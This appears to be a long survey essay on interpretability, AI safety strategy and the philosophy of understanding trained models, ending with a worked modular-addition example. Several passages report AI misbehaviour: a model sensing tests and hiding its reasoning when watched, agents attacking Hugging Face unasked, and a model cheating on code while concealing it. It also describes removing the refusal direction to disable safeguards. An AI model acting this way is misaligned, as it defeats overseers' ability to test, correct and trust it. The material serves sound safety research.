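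The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that models of biology and the physical world are nowhere near detailed enough to support such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This is a good answer for the tank and for tasks such as writing software that must meet a formal standard, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot that advises millions of people, since the world model would have to predict how they react. The proposal recommends overestimating possible effects where feasible, but if the world model treats every conversation as potentially harmful, only a chatbot that never answers could be proven safe.

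Verifiers can also examine a network directly if it is small. In 2017, Guy Katz and others proved properties of 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody can yet define mathematically what it means to mislead a user.

Guarantees of this kind reduce the need to understand the network, but they require accurate knowledge of its surroundings. Engineers have to get that knowledge by measurement, so the proposal shifts much of the empirical work from the network to its surroundings.

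### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that AI is "grown, not crafted". In their view, engineers can predict a model's behavior from its weights about as well as biologists can predict a person's behavior from their DNA.

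Amodei accepts this description in his April 2025 essay, where he quotes Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than built and compares training to growing a plant on a trellis. The description alone does not justify stopping, since people grew wheat and brewed beer for thousands of years without understanding either. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claims that AI could become far more capable than people and that training does not reliably give it the aims its developers intended.

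Evolution provides an illustration of the claim about aims. A taste for sweet food helped our ancestors find energy, and anyone observing them might have concluded that humans seek calories. Later, humans became clever enough to make sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. People could satisfy the taste without getting energy only after they gained new abilities, so studying earlier humans would not have revealed the difference between the taste and its original purpose.

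Yudkowsky and Soares think the same could happen with AI. Developers can study systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, but they have to rely on the results once a system is strong enough to do so. If a method that worked on the weaker systems then fails, nobody will be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

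Some evidence supports their worry. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell in about half of its safety tests that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Earlier models could not do this nearly as well, so a test that was informative about them may not be for a successor.

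The argument is weaker if abilities grow gradually and problems appear in mild forms first. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei regards the incident as a warning, because the damage was minimal and a more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of optimism in a 2022 essay, arguing that finding out a moderately capable system is planning something terrible does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. He is right, but clear evidence of such a plan could persuade governments to impose the halt he wants.

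### How much time study needs

In April 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI models. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems work. He wanted more interpretability research and rules that make companies disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, so they could use part of that time for interpretability.

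Amodei's dates did not fit together well. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Even if it took only five, it would be ready in 2030, three years after 2027, so a two-year lead would not be enough. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

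In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development now, though he says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Using the models of that period to study the risks of later ones, he says, was like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He believes current models are close enough to dangerous ones to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the work he would use the time for.

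Amodei shares some of Yudkowsky and Soares' doubts about learning from weaker systems, but he thinks those doubts applied more to the models of 2023 than to those of 2026. The newer models can, for example, act as agents and deceive people. Researchers can therefore use them to study the problems that matter, but a remedy found now may not work on a much stronger system.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very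 small.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for interpretability fits this timetable better than it fits a delay of a year or two, unless other safety methods are enough or AI greatly speeds up the research.

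As 80,000 Hours points out, researchers could keep studying existing AI systems while companies paused work on more powerful ones. The pause would also give researchers time to finish examining each model before companies replaced it. They would lose the chance to test their findings on stronger models, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider those tests too dangerous to run.

### How study could do harm

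Research meant to make AI safer could also lead to dangerous systems sooner. The clearest examples come from research on training. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula helped developers get a better model from the same computing power, and learning-rate transfer reduced the computing power needed to tune large models. Work on circuits has had a smaller effect. In 2022 Dan Fu, Tri Dao and others used tests based on induction heads to design H3, a possible alternative to the transformer's attention, but transformers have remained dominant.

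Interpretability could also speed development by increasing demand for AI. Amodei says companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set firm limits on its errors, and he wants Anthropic to profit from solving this problem. He also admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field. If so, successful safety research could leave less time for further safety research, though spending on chips probably shortens that time much more.

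Research into how models work can also be misused. In 2024 Andy Arditi and others found that each of 13 open chat models relied on a single direction in its activations to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a model's weights could remove that direction and disable most refusals. People could already do this by retraining the model, but the finding made it easier and cheaper.

A method for detecting bad behaviour can also lose its value if developers train against it. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that such training partly rewards a model for having bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on a programming task. The model often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training against a model's activations, rather than its written reasoning, could have the same result.

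Barez and colleagues also list false confidence as a risk of mechanistic interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God", though such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no connection to religion. In Rudin's example from image recognition, a map of the parts of a photograph that a network used as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map might have thought it explained the network's decision.

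The harm depends on how much people overrate a method. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If the test actually catches only 30%, the chance is 7.2%, and a company that believes it catches 90% will underestimate the risk more than sixfold. The test still lowers the risk from 10% to 7.2%, so it does harm only if the company takes chances it would otherwise have avoided.

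Researchers can limit this danger by reporting how often their methods fail, but companies also have to act on the reports. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who tested Astra told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

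## What counts as understanding a trained model

Before people can say whether they understand a model well enough to use it, they have to settle what understanding it would involve. Understanding a trained model could mean being able to predict its behaviour on new inputs, change that behaviour at will, or derive the model from its training. It could also mean knowing what its internal parts do, having a description much shorter than the weights, or having an account of the model that a person can grasp. A researcher can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others, so two people can know the same facts about a model and still disagree about whether anyone understands it.

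### Predicting and changing what a model does

A user who has read about GPT-4's letter-counting errors can predict that the model will count less accurately when the right answer is 29 than when it is 30. The user can predict this without knowing anything about the model's internal parts, but cannot correct the fault. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an extreme case, an oracle that predicts every observation correctly and gives no reasons. An exact copy of GPT-4 would be such an oracle about GPT-4. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, recounts their argument that an oracle of this kind would not be a scientific theory, because scientists could not grasp how its predictions arise.

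Prediction also differs from control. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. James Woodward bases his account of explanation on this difference. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and that the answers must hold when somebody intervenes. Woodward (2000) defines an intervention as an outside process that changes one thing, X, in such a way that any change in another thing, Y, results entirely from the change in X. Pushing the needle is an intervention on the barometer in this sense.

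Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a1 × water + a2 × fertiliser + unknown influences

Suppose a1 is 3 centimetres per litre. If a gardener gives the plant one more litre of water and it grows about 3 centimetres taller, the formula explains something about the plant's height, even though the formula is not a law of nature and the gardener may know nothing about plant cells.

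Trained models suit Woodward's definition well. A researcher can overwrite one activation and leave the input, the parameters and all earlier activations unchanged, so any change in the output must come through that activation. As with the plant's water, people can remove the direction that makes chat models refuse harmful requests, and so stop most refusals, without knowing how the model detects such requests.

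Woodward's account, on which explanations are good because they answer what-if questions, has difficulty explaining why anyone should want a summary of a model. A computer can use the complete list of weights to answer every such question, so by this standard the list is the best explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of the account can show that higher-level explanations are not mistaken, but apparently cannot show that they are ever better than detailed physical ones. Researchers who look for algorithms and circuits in models assume that higher-level explanations are sometimes better.

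### Naming the parts

Biologists often explain something by finding its mechanism, meaning the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. According to The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the component must be part of the whole, and an experimenter must be able to change the whole's behaviour by changing the component, and change the component by changing the whole's behaviour. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (Craver and Glennan, 2021) describes the test as extending Woodward's account to experiments that connect different levels.

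The induction head meets both conditions of the test. It responds to repeated words, and removing it makes small models worse at using earlier text. A component would fail if it responded to repeated words but removing it changed nothing, or if removing it damaged everything the model does but it didn't respond specifically to repetition.

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can intervene on a whole and its part separately, because changing the part already changes the whole. The objection matters little in practice for trained models, because an experimenter can change the whole model's behaviour by changing the input, which is not part of the head, and then record what the head does.

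Many accounts of a system mention its parts without explaining anything. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) distinguishes explanations from data summaries, sketches that use a filler term in place of the crucial step, and accounts of how something could possibly work. His example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which closely reproduced the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre although nobody yet knew what in the cell membrane let the charged particles through.

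Claims about trained models fall into the same groups:

- The formula for a language model's average error is a data summary.
- "An attention head works out who 'she' refers to" is a sketch, because "works out" covers the step that needs explaining.
- The three-unit network labelled "at least one, but not both" shows how a network could possibly detect that exactly one input is 1. A trained network might use "one without the other" instead.
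- To find out how a particular trained network actually does it, someone has to test that network, for example by giving it the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, on which the two methods disagree.

The test with 0.5 and 0.5 uses only the network's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers have undervalued this kind of evidence. It recommends experiments on edge cases and on how networks break down, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

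Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature". Researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A researcher can know one without the other. They may discover that a model represents the language of a text but not where it does so, or find a direction that strongly affects the output without knowing what it represents.

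A list of parts and roles may still be useless. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) complains that philosophers of mechanism have said little more than that some explanations show how things work. She argues that their rules do not exclude accounts that mention a mechanism but are plainly inadequate. Trained models strengthen her complaint, because an inventory of every unit in a network, with the role "multiplies, adds and passes on the result", correctly describes parts, activities and organisation. Guest and colleagues accept something close to this as the mechanism, but most interpretability researchers want parts whose roles concern the task.

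Even after finding such roles, researchers may not be able to predict what the model will do, because something else can override those roles. For example, Leela's learned preferences sometimes override its look-ahead.

### Deriving the model from its training

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that a thing can be explained by its causes or by the organised capacities of its parts. For a trained model, a causal explanation describes how training produced it. Simon and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms that networks have learned, and that much work remains to explain how and why those mechanisms form.

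In one sense, anyone can derive Karpathy's name-predicting network from its training. Running his code with the same data and the same random numbers will produce the same parameters, but it won't show what any of them does. A useful derivation gets from the training conditions to some property of the network by reasoning, without rerunning the training. The prediction that language models would count better when the answer is a common number was a small derivation of this kind, though it didn't identify any internal parts. The researchers who discovered induction heads identified a mechanism but didn't explain how training forms it.

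### Short descriptions and graspable ones

A shorter description of a trained model does little on its own to help people understand it. Developers often store each weight of a language model in 4 bits instead of 16. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size and the model behaves much as before, but nobody understands it any better. Some researchers look for understanding in the training code because it is much shorter than the weights it produces, but its length alone is little reason to look there.

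The length of a calculation matters because people have limited time. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At one operation a second, a person could produce a token from Karpathy's network, which has 4,192 parameters, in a little over two hours. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, it would take about 4,400 years of continuous work.

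The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined this limit in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person, the time, and what counts as relevant. Humphreys points out that one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

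Whether people can understand a trained model depends partly on which of its details count as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, Chinchilla is essentially opaque to human beings, and so is any large spreadsheet. If only the learned algorithm is relevant, research may be able to remove the opacity. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the similar problem of tracking every molecule in a glass of water, which would produce a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

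In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) describes three kinds of transparency and argues that each can exist without the others. She thinks people can often get part of what they want even when full transparency isn't possible.

| Kind | What a person knows | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | which algorithm the system carries out | People can trace a small neural network unit by unit and still not know why it classifies pictures correctly |
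| Structural | how the code carries out the algorithm | Astronomers ran the same model in two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed |
| Run | what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data | Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt their data |

Creel adds that functional transparency may concern either the learning rule or the learned algorithm. She also thinks Lipton's test sets too low a standard if it concerns a single prediction. Being able to follow only the path that leads straight to an error message would not make the whole program transparent.

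De Regt's criterion, as Beisbart reports it in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, is that a theory is intelligible to a person to the extent that they can draw conclusions from it without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist knows without calculating that heating a sealed can raises the pressure and may burst it.

Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart also uses, lists six abilities involved in understanding why something happens. Suppose a small model uses an induction head to continue A B C D A with B. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and repeat it in their own words. They can work out from the mechanism that the model will answer B, and that it would have answered E if the text had been A E C D A. They can also give the right explanation for either answer when shown it.

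An account can be easy to grasp and still be wrong, as the popular explanation of batch normalisation probably was. For this reason, Beisbart leaves feelings of understanding out of his definition. He cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that a satisfying sense of insight has often accompanied very poor explanations.

A true account may also be too complicated to grasp. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, separate two reasons why people find networks opaque. Training does not supply an explanation, and the explanation might not be simple even if somebody found it. Interpretability research can supply an explanation without making it simple. Chirimuuta, whom they quote, thinks that even if researchers could write down the equations inside a trained network, they would be much harder to understand than older models because they would be nonlinear and have far more terms.

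### Understanding the world by means of a model

Much of the philosophical debate about neural networks concerns what scientists can learn from them about other things, such as the weather. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that Jonathan Weyn and others trained in 2021 to make global forecasts of four weather variables. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model, although the researchers had used almost no meteorology to build them. A forecaster could learn from the networks that Thursday will be hot without understanding why.

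According to Beisbart, understanding why something happens requires a correct explanation, reasons to accept it and the ability to use it. A network could supply all this only if it contained an explanation, and scientists usually do not know whether it does. They can still use networks to gather facts for an explanation. For example, researchers could train one network with soil moisture data and another without it, to see whether the data improve heatwave forecasts.

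Chirimuuta sees a trade-off between prediction and understanding. In the 1980s, neuroscientists estimated the direction of an arm movement from brain activity by averaging the directions that individual nerve cells responded to most strongly, giving more weight to cells that fired faster. The method rests on some false assumptions, but it is easy to understand. Later neural networks predicted movements more accurately but were much harder to follow. Crook and Kästner reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and that a difficult model may teach them more about the brain than an easy one if they put in the work to interpret it.

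People can also understand a model without learning much about the world. Suppose a network detects pneumonia in X-rays partly from the marks that a hospital with many seriously ill patients prints on its images. A researcher who discovered this would understand the network much better but learn nothing about lungs.

When researchers study a trained model for its own sake, they treat it as other scientists treat the brain or the weather, and use other models to investigate it. OpenAI's sparse transformers are scientific models of ordinary dense ones, and so are the simplified replacements that researchers build for parts of a language model. Even if such a replacement is perfectly clear, researchers still have to ask whether the original works the same way.

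### How much of the loss an explanation recovers

Interpretability researchers have turned parts of these ideas into measurements. One common score applies when an explanation can stand in for part of a model. A researcher might describe the activations of one layer as combinations of features, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher then rebuilds the activations from the features, puts them back into the model and measures how well the model predicts text:

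recovered loss = (loss with the part removed − loss under the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − the model's own loss)

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0. Removing the layer's activations raises it to 5.0, and replacing them with the rebuilt ones gives 3.2. The score is (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9. An explanation that did no better than removing the activations would score 0, and a perfect substitute would score 1.

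The missing tenth is an average, so very different faults could produce it. The loss under the explanation is 0.2 too high. If the extra loss is spread evenly, the probability of the right token is about 18% lower everywhere, which may not matter much. But the explanation could be perfect for 98% of tokens and raise the loss by 10 for the other 2%. For those tokens, the probability of the right token would be about 22,000 times too small. If they included most doses of medicine, a doctor could not rely on the explanation. The same error on only one token in a million would lower the score by just 0.000005.

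The score also depends on how the layer is removed. Barez and colleagues mention three common methods: setting the activations to zero, setting them to their average, or replacing them with random noise. If a harsher method raised the loss to 13.0 instead of 5.0, the same explanation would score 9.8 / 10, or 0.98. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If removal gave a loss of 5.0, an explanation with a loss of 5.4 would score −0.2, because it would do worse than removing the layer.

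Recovered loss compares only results, so a network that computes "one without the other" would score as a perfect replacement for one that computes "at least one, but not both" on the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s, even though the two networks use different methods.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Atticus Geiger and others developed causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a model computes its outputs by a particular method. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and proposes which of the model's activations correspond to each of the algorithm's intermediate results. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if changing an intermediate result always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

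Take a network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that it first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to their sum, and that a certain group of activations holds the sum of the first two. The test uses two inputs:

1. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6, and the sum of the first two numbers is 3.
2. The researcher runs it on 4, 7 and 6. It answers 17, and the sum of the first two numbers is 11. The researcher stores the activations in the group.
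3. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrites the group with the stored activations.

If the network uses the proposed algorithm, it should now add 11 and 3 and answer 14, which is wrong for both inputs. A different answer would suggest that the group has a different role.

| Answer after the swap | What the group probably holds |
|---|---|
| 14 | the sum of the first two numbers (11 + 3) |
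| 9 | only the first number (4 + 2 + 3) |
| 11 | only the second number (1 + 7 + 3) |
| 17 | the final answer, or all three numbers |
| 6 | nothing that the network uses here |

One swap that gives 14 could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A related method, causal scrubbing, makes replacements that should not change the network's answer. For example, the researcher could take the group's activations from the input 0, 3 and 7, where the first two numbers also add up to 3, and the network should still answer 6.

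These tests address several of the philosophers' demands. Each swap is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the activations are given a role in a mechanism, as Craver wanted. The algorithm is short enough to grasp and would give people functional transparency in Creel's sense. But the researcher decides where to look for each intermediate result, and a wrong algorithm can pass if the researcher has enough freedom in that choice.

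### Leaving nothing out and putting nothing extra in

Researchers who describe the circuit behind a model's behaviour want it to be complete, meaning it includes everything the model uses for that behaviour, and minimal, meaning it includes nothing else. A whole model is always a complete explanation of itself but hardly ever a minimal one.

The two requirements can conflict when a model has a backup. Suppose that part A produces a behaviour and that part B does the same job if A is missing. An account that names only A reproduces the behaviour but is incomplete, because someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when A was removed. Adding B makes the account complete but seems to break the rule against extra parts, since removing B from the intact model changes nothing.

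In 2022, Kevin Wang and others studied how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to end a sentence. They counted a part as needed if removing it makes a difference, even if only after some other parts of the circuit have been removed. For example, if parts A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, removing B stops it once A is gone, so B belongs in the circuit. A part whose removal never makes a difference does not belong. For the circuit to be complete, removing any set of its parts should affect the circuit and the whole model alike. A circuit with many parts has too many such sets to try them all, so researchers test a sample.

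Backup components are common in real models. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Five tests together

Researchers choose different measures for different methods. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report only favourable examples and leave out comparisons with simple alternatives. In their survey, they propose putting every explanation through five kinds of test.

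| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores given to parts match the parts' real effects? | Compare each score with what happens when a researcher replaces the part's activations |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Recovered loss, or the share of inputs on which changing the parts has a noticeable effect |
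| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with other random starts, settings and wordings of the prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Remove the parts, then remove everything else, then check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Compare how well people predict the model or repair its errors with and without it |

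Their necessity score is the share of performance the model loses when a researcher removes the parts, and their sufficiency score is the share that remains when only those parts are active. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 45% without the circuit and 72% with the circuit alone, necessity is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Both scores are needed because, in the backup case, part A would score 1 for sufficiency and 0 for necessity.

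A necessity score can understate how much a model depends on a circuit. On questions with two possible answers, a model that has completely lost the ability still gets 50% right by guessing. If it started at 90%, the necessity score is only 0.44, even though the circuit was indispensable. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each result with the result of removing the same number of parts at random.

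The test of human interpretability comes closest to what de Regt and Hills had in mind. If people correctly predict a model's answers to new questions 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by ten percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may not help a doctor. Readers could also rate a persuasive explanation highly even if it isn't faithful to the model, so measuring their predictions is better than asking whether they feel they understand.

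Barez and colleagues admit that other measures might work as well as theirs, that any pass mark is partly arbitrary, and that running all the tests may require too many resources for large studies. Their framework also leaves out one thing people mean by understanding, because a mechanism could pass every test without anyone knowing why training produced it. Short explanations score better only indirectly, when people find them easier to use.

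### One thing in degrees, or several things for different purposes

Crook and Kästner treat understanding a model as a single thing that comes in degrees. In their view, people who understand a model can roughly predict its behavior without exact calculation, answer many kinds of question about it well, and intervene on it or at least describe how they would. These abilities should improve together because knowledge of the algorithm supports all of them. For example, knowing how a bracket-counting circuit works let OpenAI's researchers predict its mistakes on long lists, and also shows which signal to strengthen to correct one. On this view, someone who can only predict a model or only control it has a small amount of the usual kind of understanding rather than a different kind.

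Williams and colleagues prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several overlapping accounts made for different aims. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one simple event in a larger mechanism or describe it in terms of the channels in the cell's membrane, and neither is the one true description. They also doubt that a neural network has one true set of parts. When researchers use larger sparse autoencoders, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which many regard as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues think this may be no more of a problem than the choice between a map of a country and a map of a city. They would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

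Comparisons between people support the pluralist view. Suppose one researcher can predict 95% of a model's answers but can't change any of them, while another can switch its refusals on and off but predicts its answers poorly. Which of them understands the model better depends on what the understanding is for. A teacher deciding whether to let pupils use a chatbot for arithmetic needs the first researcher, and an engineer trying to stop it from refusing harmless questions needs the second.

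Pluralism could make understanding too easy to claim, because a company might choose a purpose that its present knowledge already serves. Stating the purpose helps to prevent this, since others can then test whether the company can do what it says. Some purposes also require a more complete explanation than others. An explanation that recovers nine tenths of the loss may be enough for a developer who wants fewer spelling mistakes, but not for one who wants to show that a model will never help with a dangerous request, because an exception could lie in the remaining tenth.

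## A worked example: a small network that does modular addition

The different senses of understanding are easier to compare on a network so small that researchers can test every possible input. The best-studied example does modular addition. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder left after dividing their ordinary sum by p. Hours on a clock, for example, are added modulo 12. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

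In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ordinary units, and about 227,000 parameters. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network starts with no information about the order or size of the numbers, because each one is a separate symbol with its own list of random parameters. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

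The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but still did badly on the test questions, so it had apparently memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and others had reported such late jumps in 2022, and researchers call them grokking.

### Numbers as angles

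Nanda's group found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, the coordinates of the point on the circle. It combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

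cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 3 and 6, this is (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if c is right and smaller otherwise.

Numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. At frequency k, each number is k × 360/p degrees further on than the one before. The network uses several frequencies at once and adds up the results:

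score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The table gives the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, which are its neighbours on the circle. Those neighbours are further away at k = 2, so using both frequencies widens the lead to 1.60.

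Using several frequencies matters much more modulo 113. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998, less than 0.002 below the right one, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

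### Testing the explanation

A formula that solves the problem is not necessarily the one the network uses. To check, the researchers used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Arbitrary parameters would contain a little of all 56 possible frequencies. In this network, the parameters representing the input numbers contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the later parts used five of those.

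The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss on the test questions. Blind guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
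| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

The improvements have no practical value, since the intact network already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%, but they suggest that the researchers had removed noise. The last row is stronger evidence, because removing ten of the 512 directions left the network worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues also trained four more networks from other random starts. These used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

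### Progress before the sudden rise

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in copies of the network saved during training, using two measurements they called progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its final scores, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised the answers barely depends on those frequencies, so excluded loss rises only when the network starts to rely on the circular method.

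| Passes through the training data | What the network does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorises the training answers | training loss and excluded loss both fall |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | builds the circular method | excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while test loss stays flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | loses the memorised answers | test loss drops suddenly and the parameters shrink sharply |

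The learning rule included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger parameters than the circular method does, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards the circular method. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity, the network never grokked.

For 8,000 passes, the network was building a general method while its test score hardly changed. An evaluator who saw only the network's outputs would have missed this, which is good evidence for studying the inside of models as well as their behaviour. However, the researchers chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the test score will jump.

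*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks may contain much of the method even when they never grok. The study trained simpler networks on data with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. It then measured where each unit's wave starts and built idealised networks from clean waves with the same starting points. These were right 95.8% of the time. Because the study supplied the clean waves, this result shows that the original networks' units were correctly lined up, but not that those networks already had a working algorithm.

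### A second algorithm

The trigonometric identities involve multiplying activations, which attention heads can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that both numbers always got equal weight. These networks still learned to add, but by a different method. The researchers called the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

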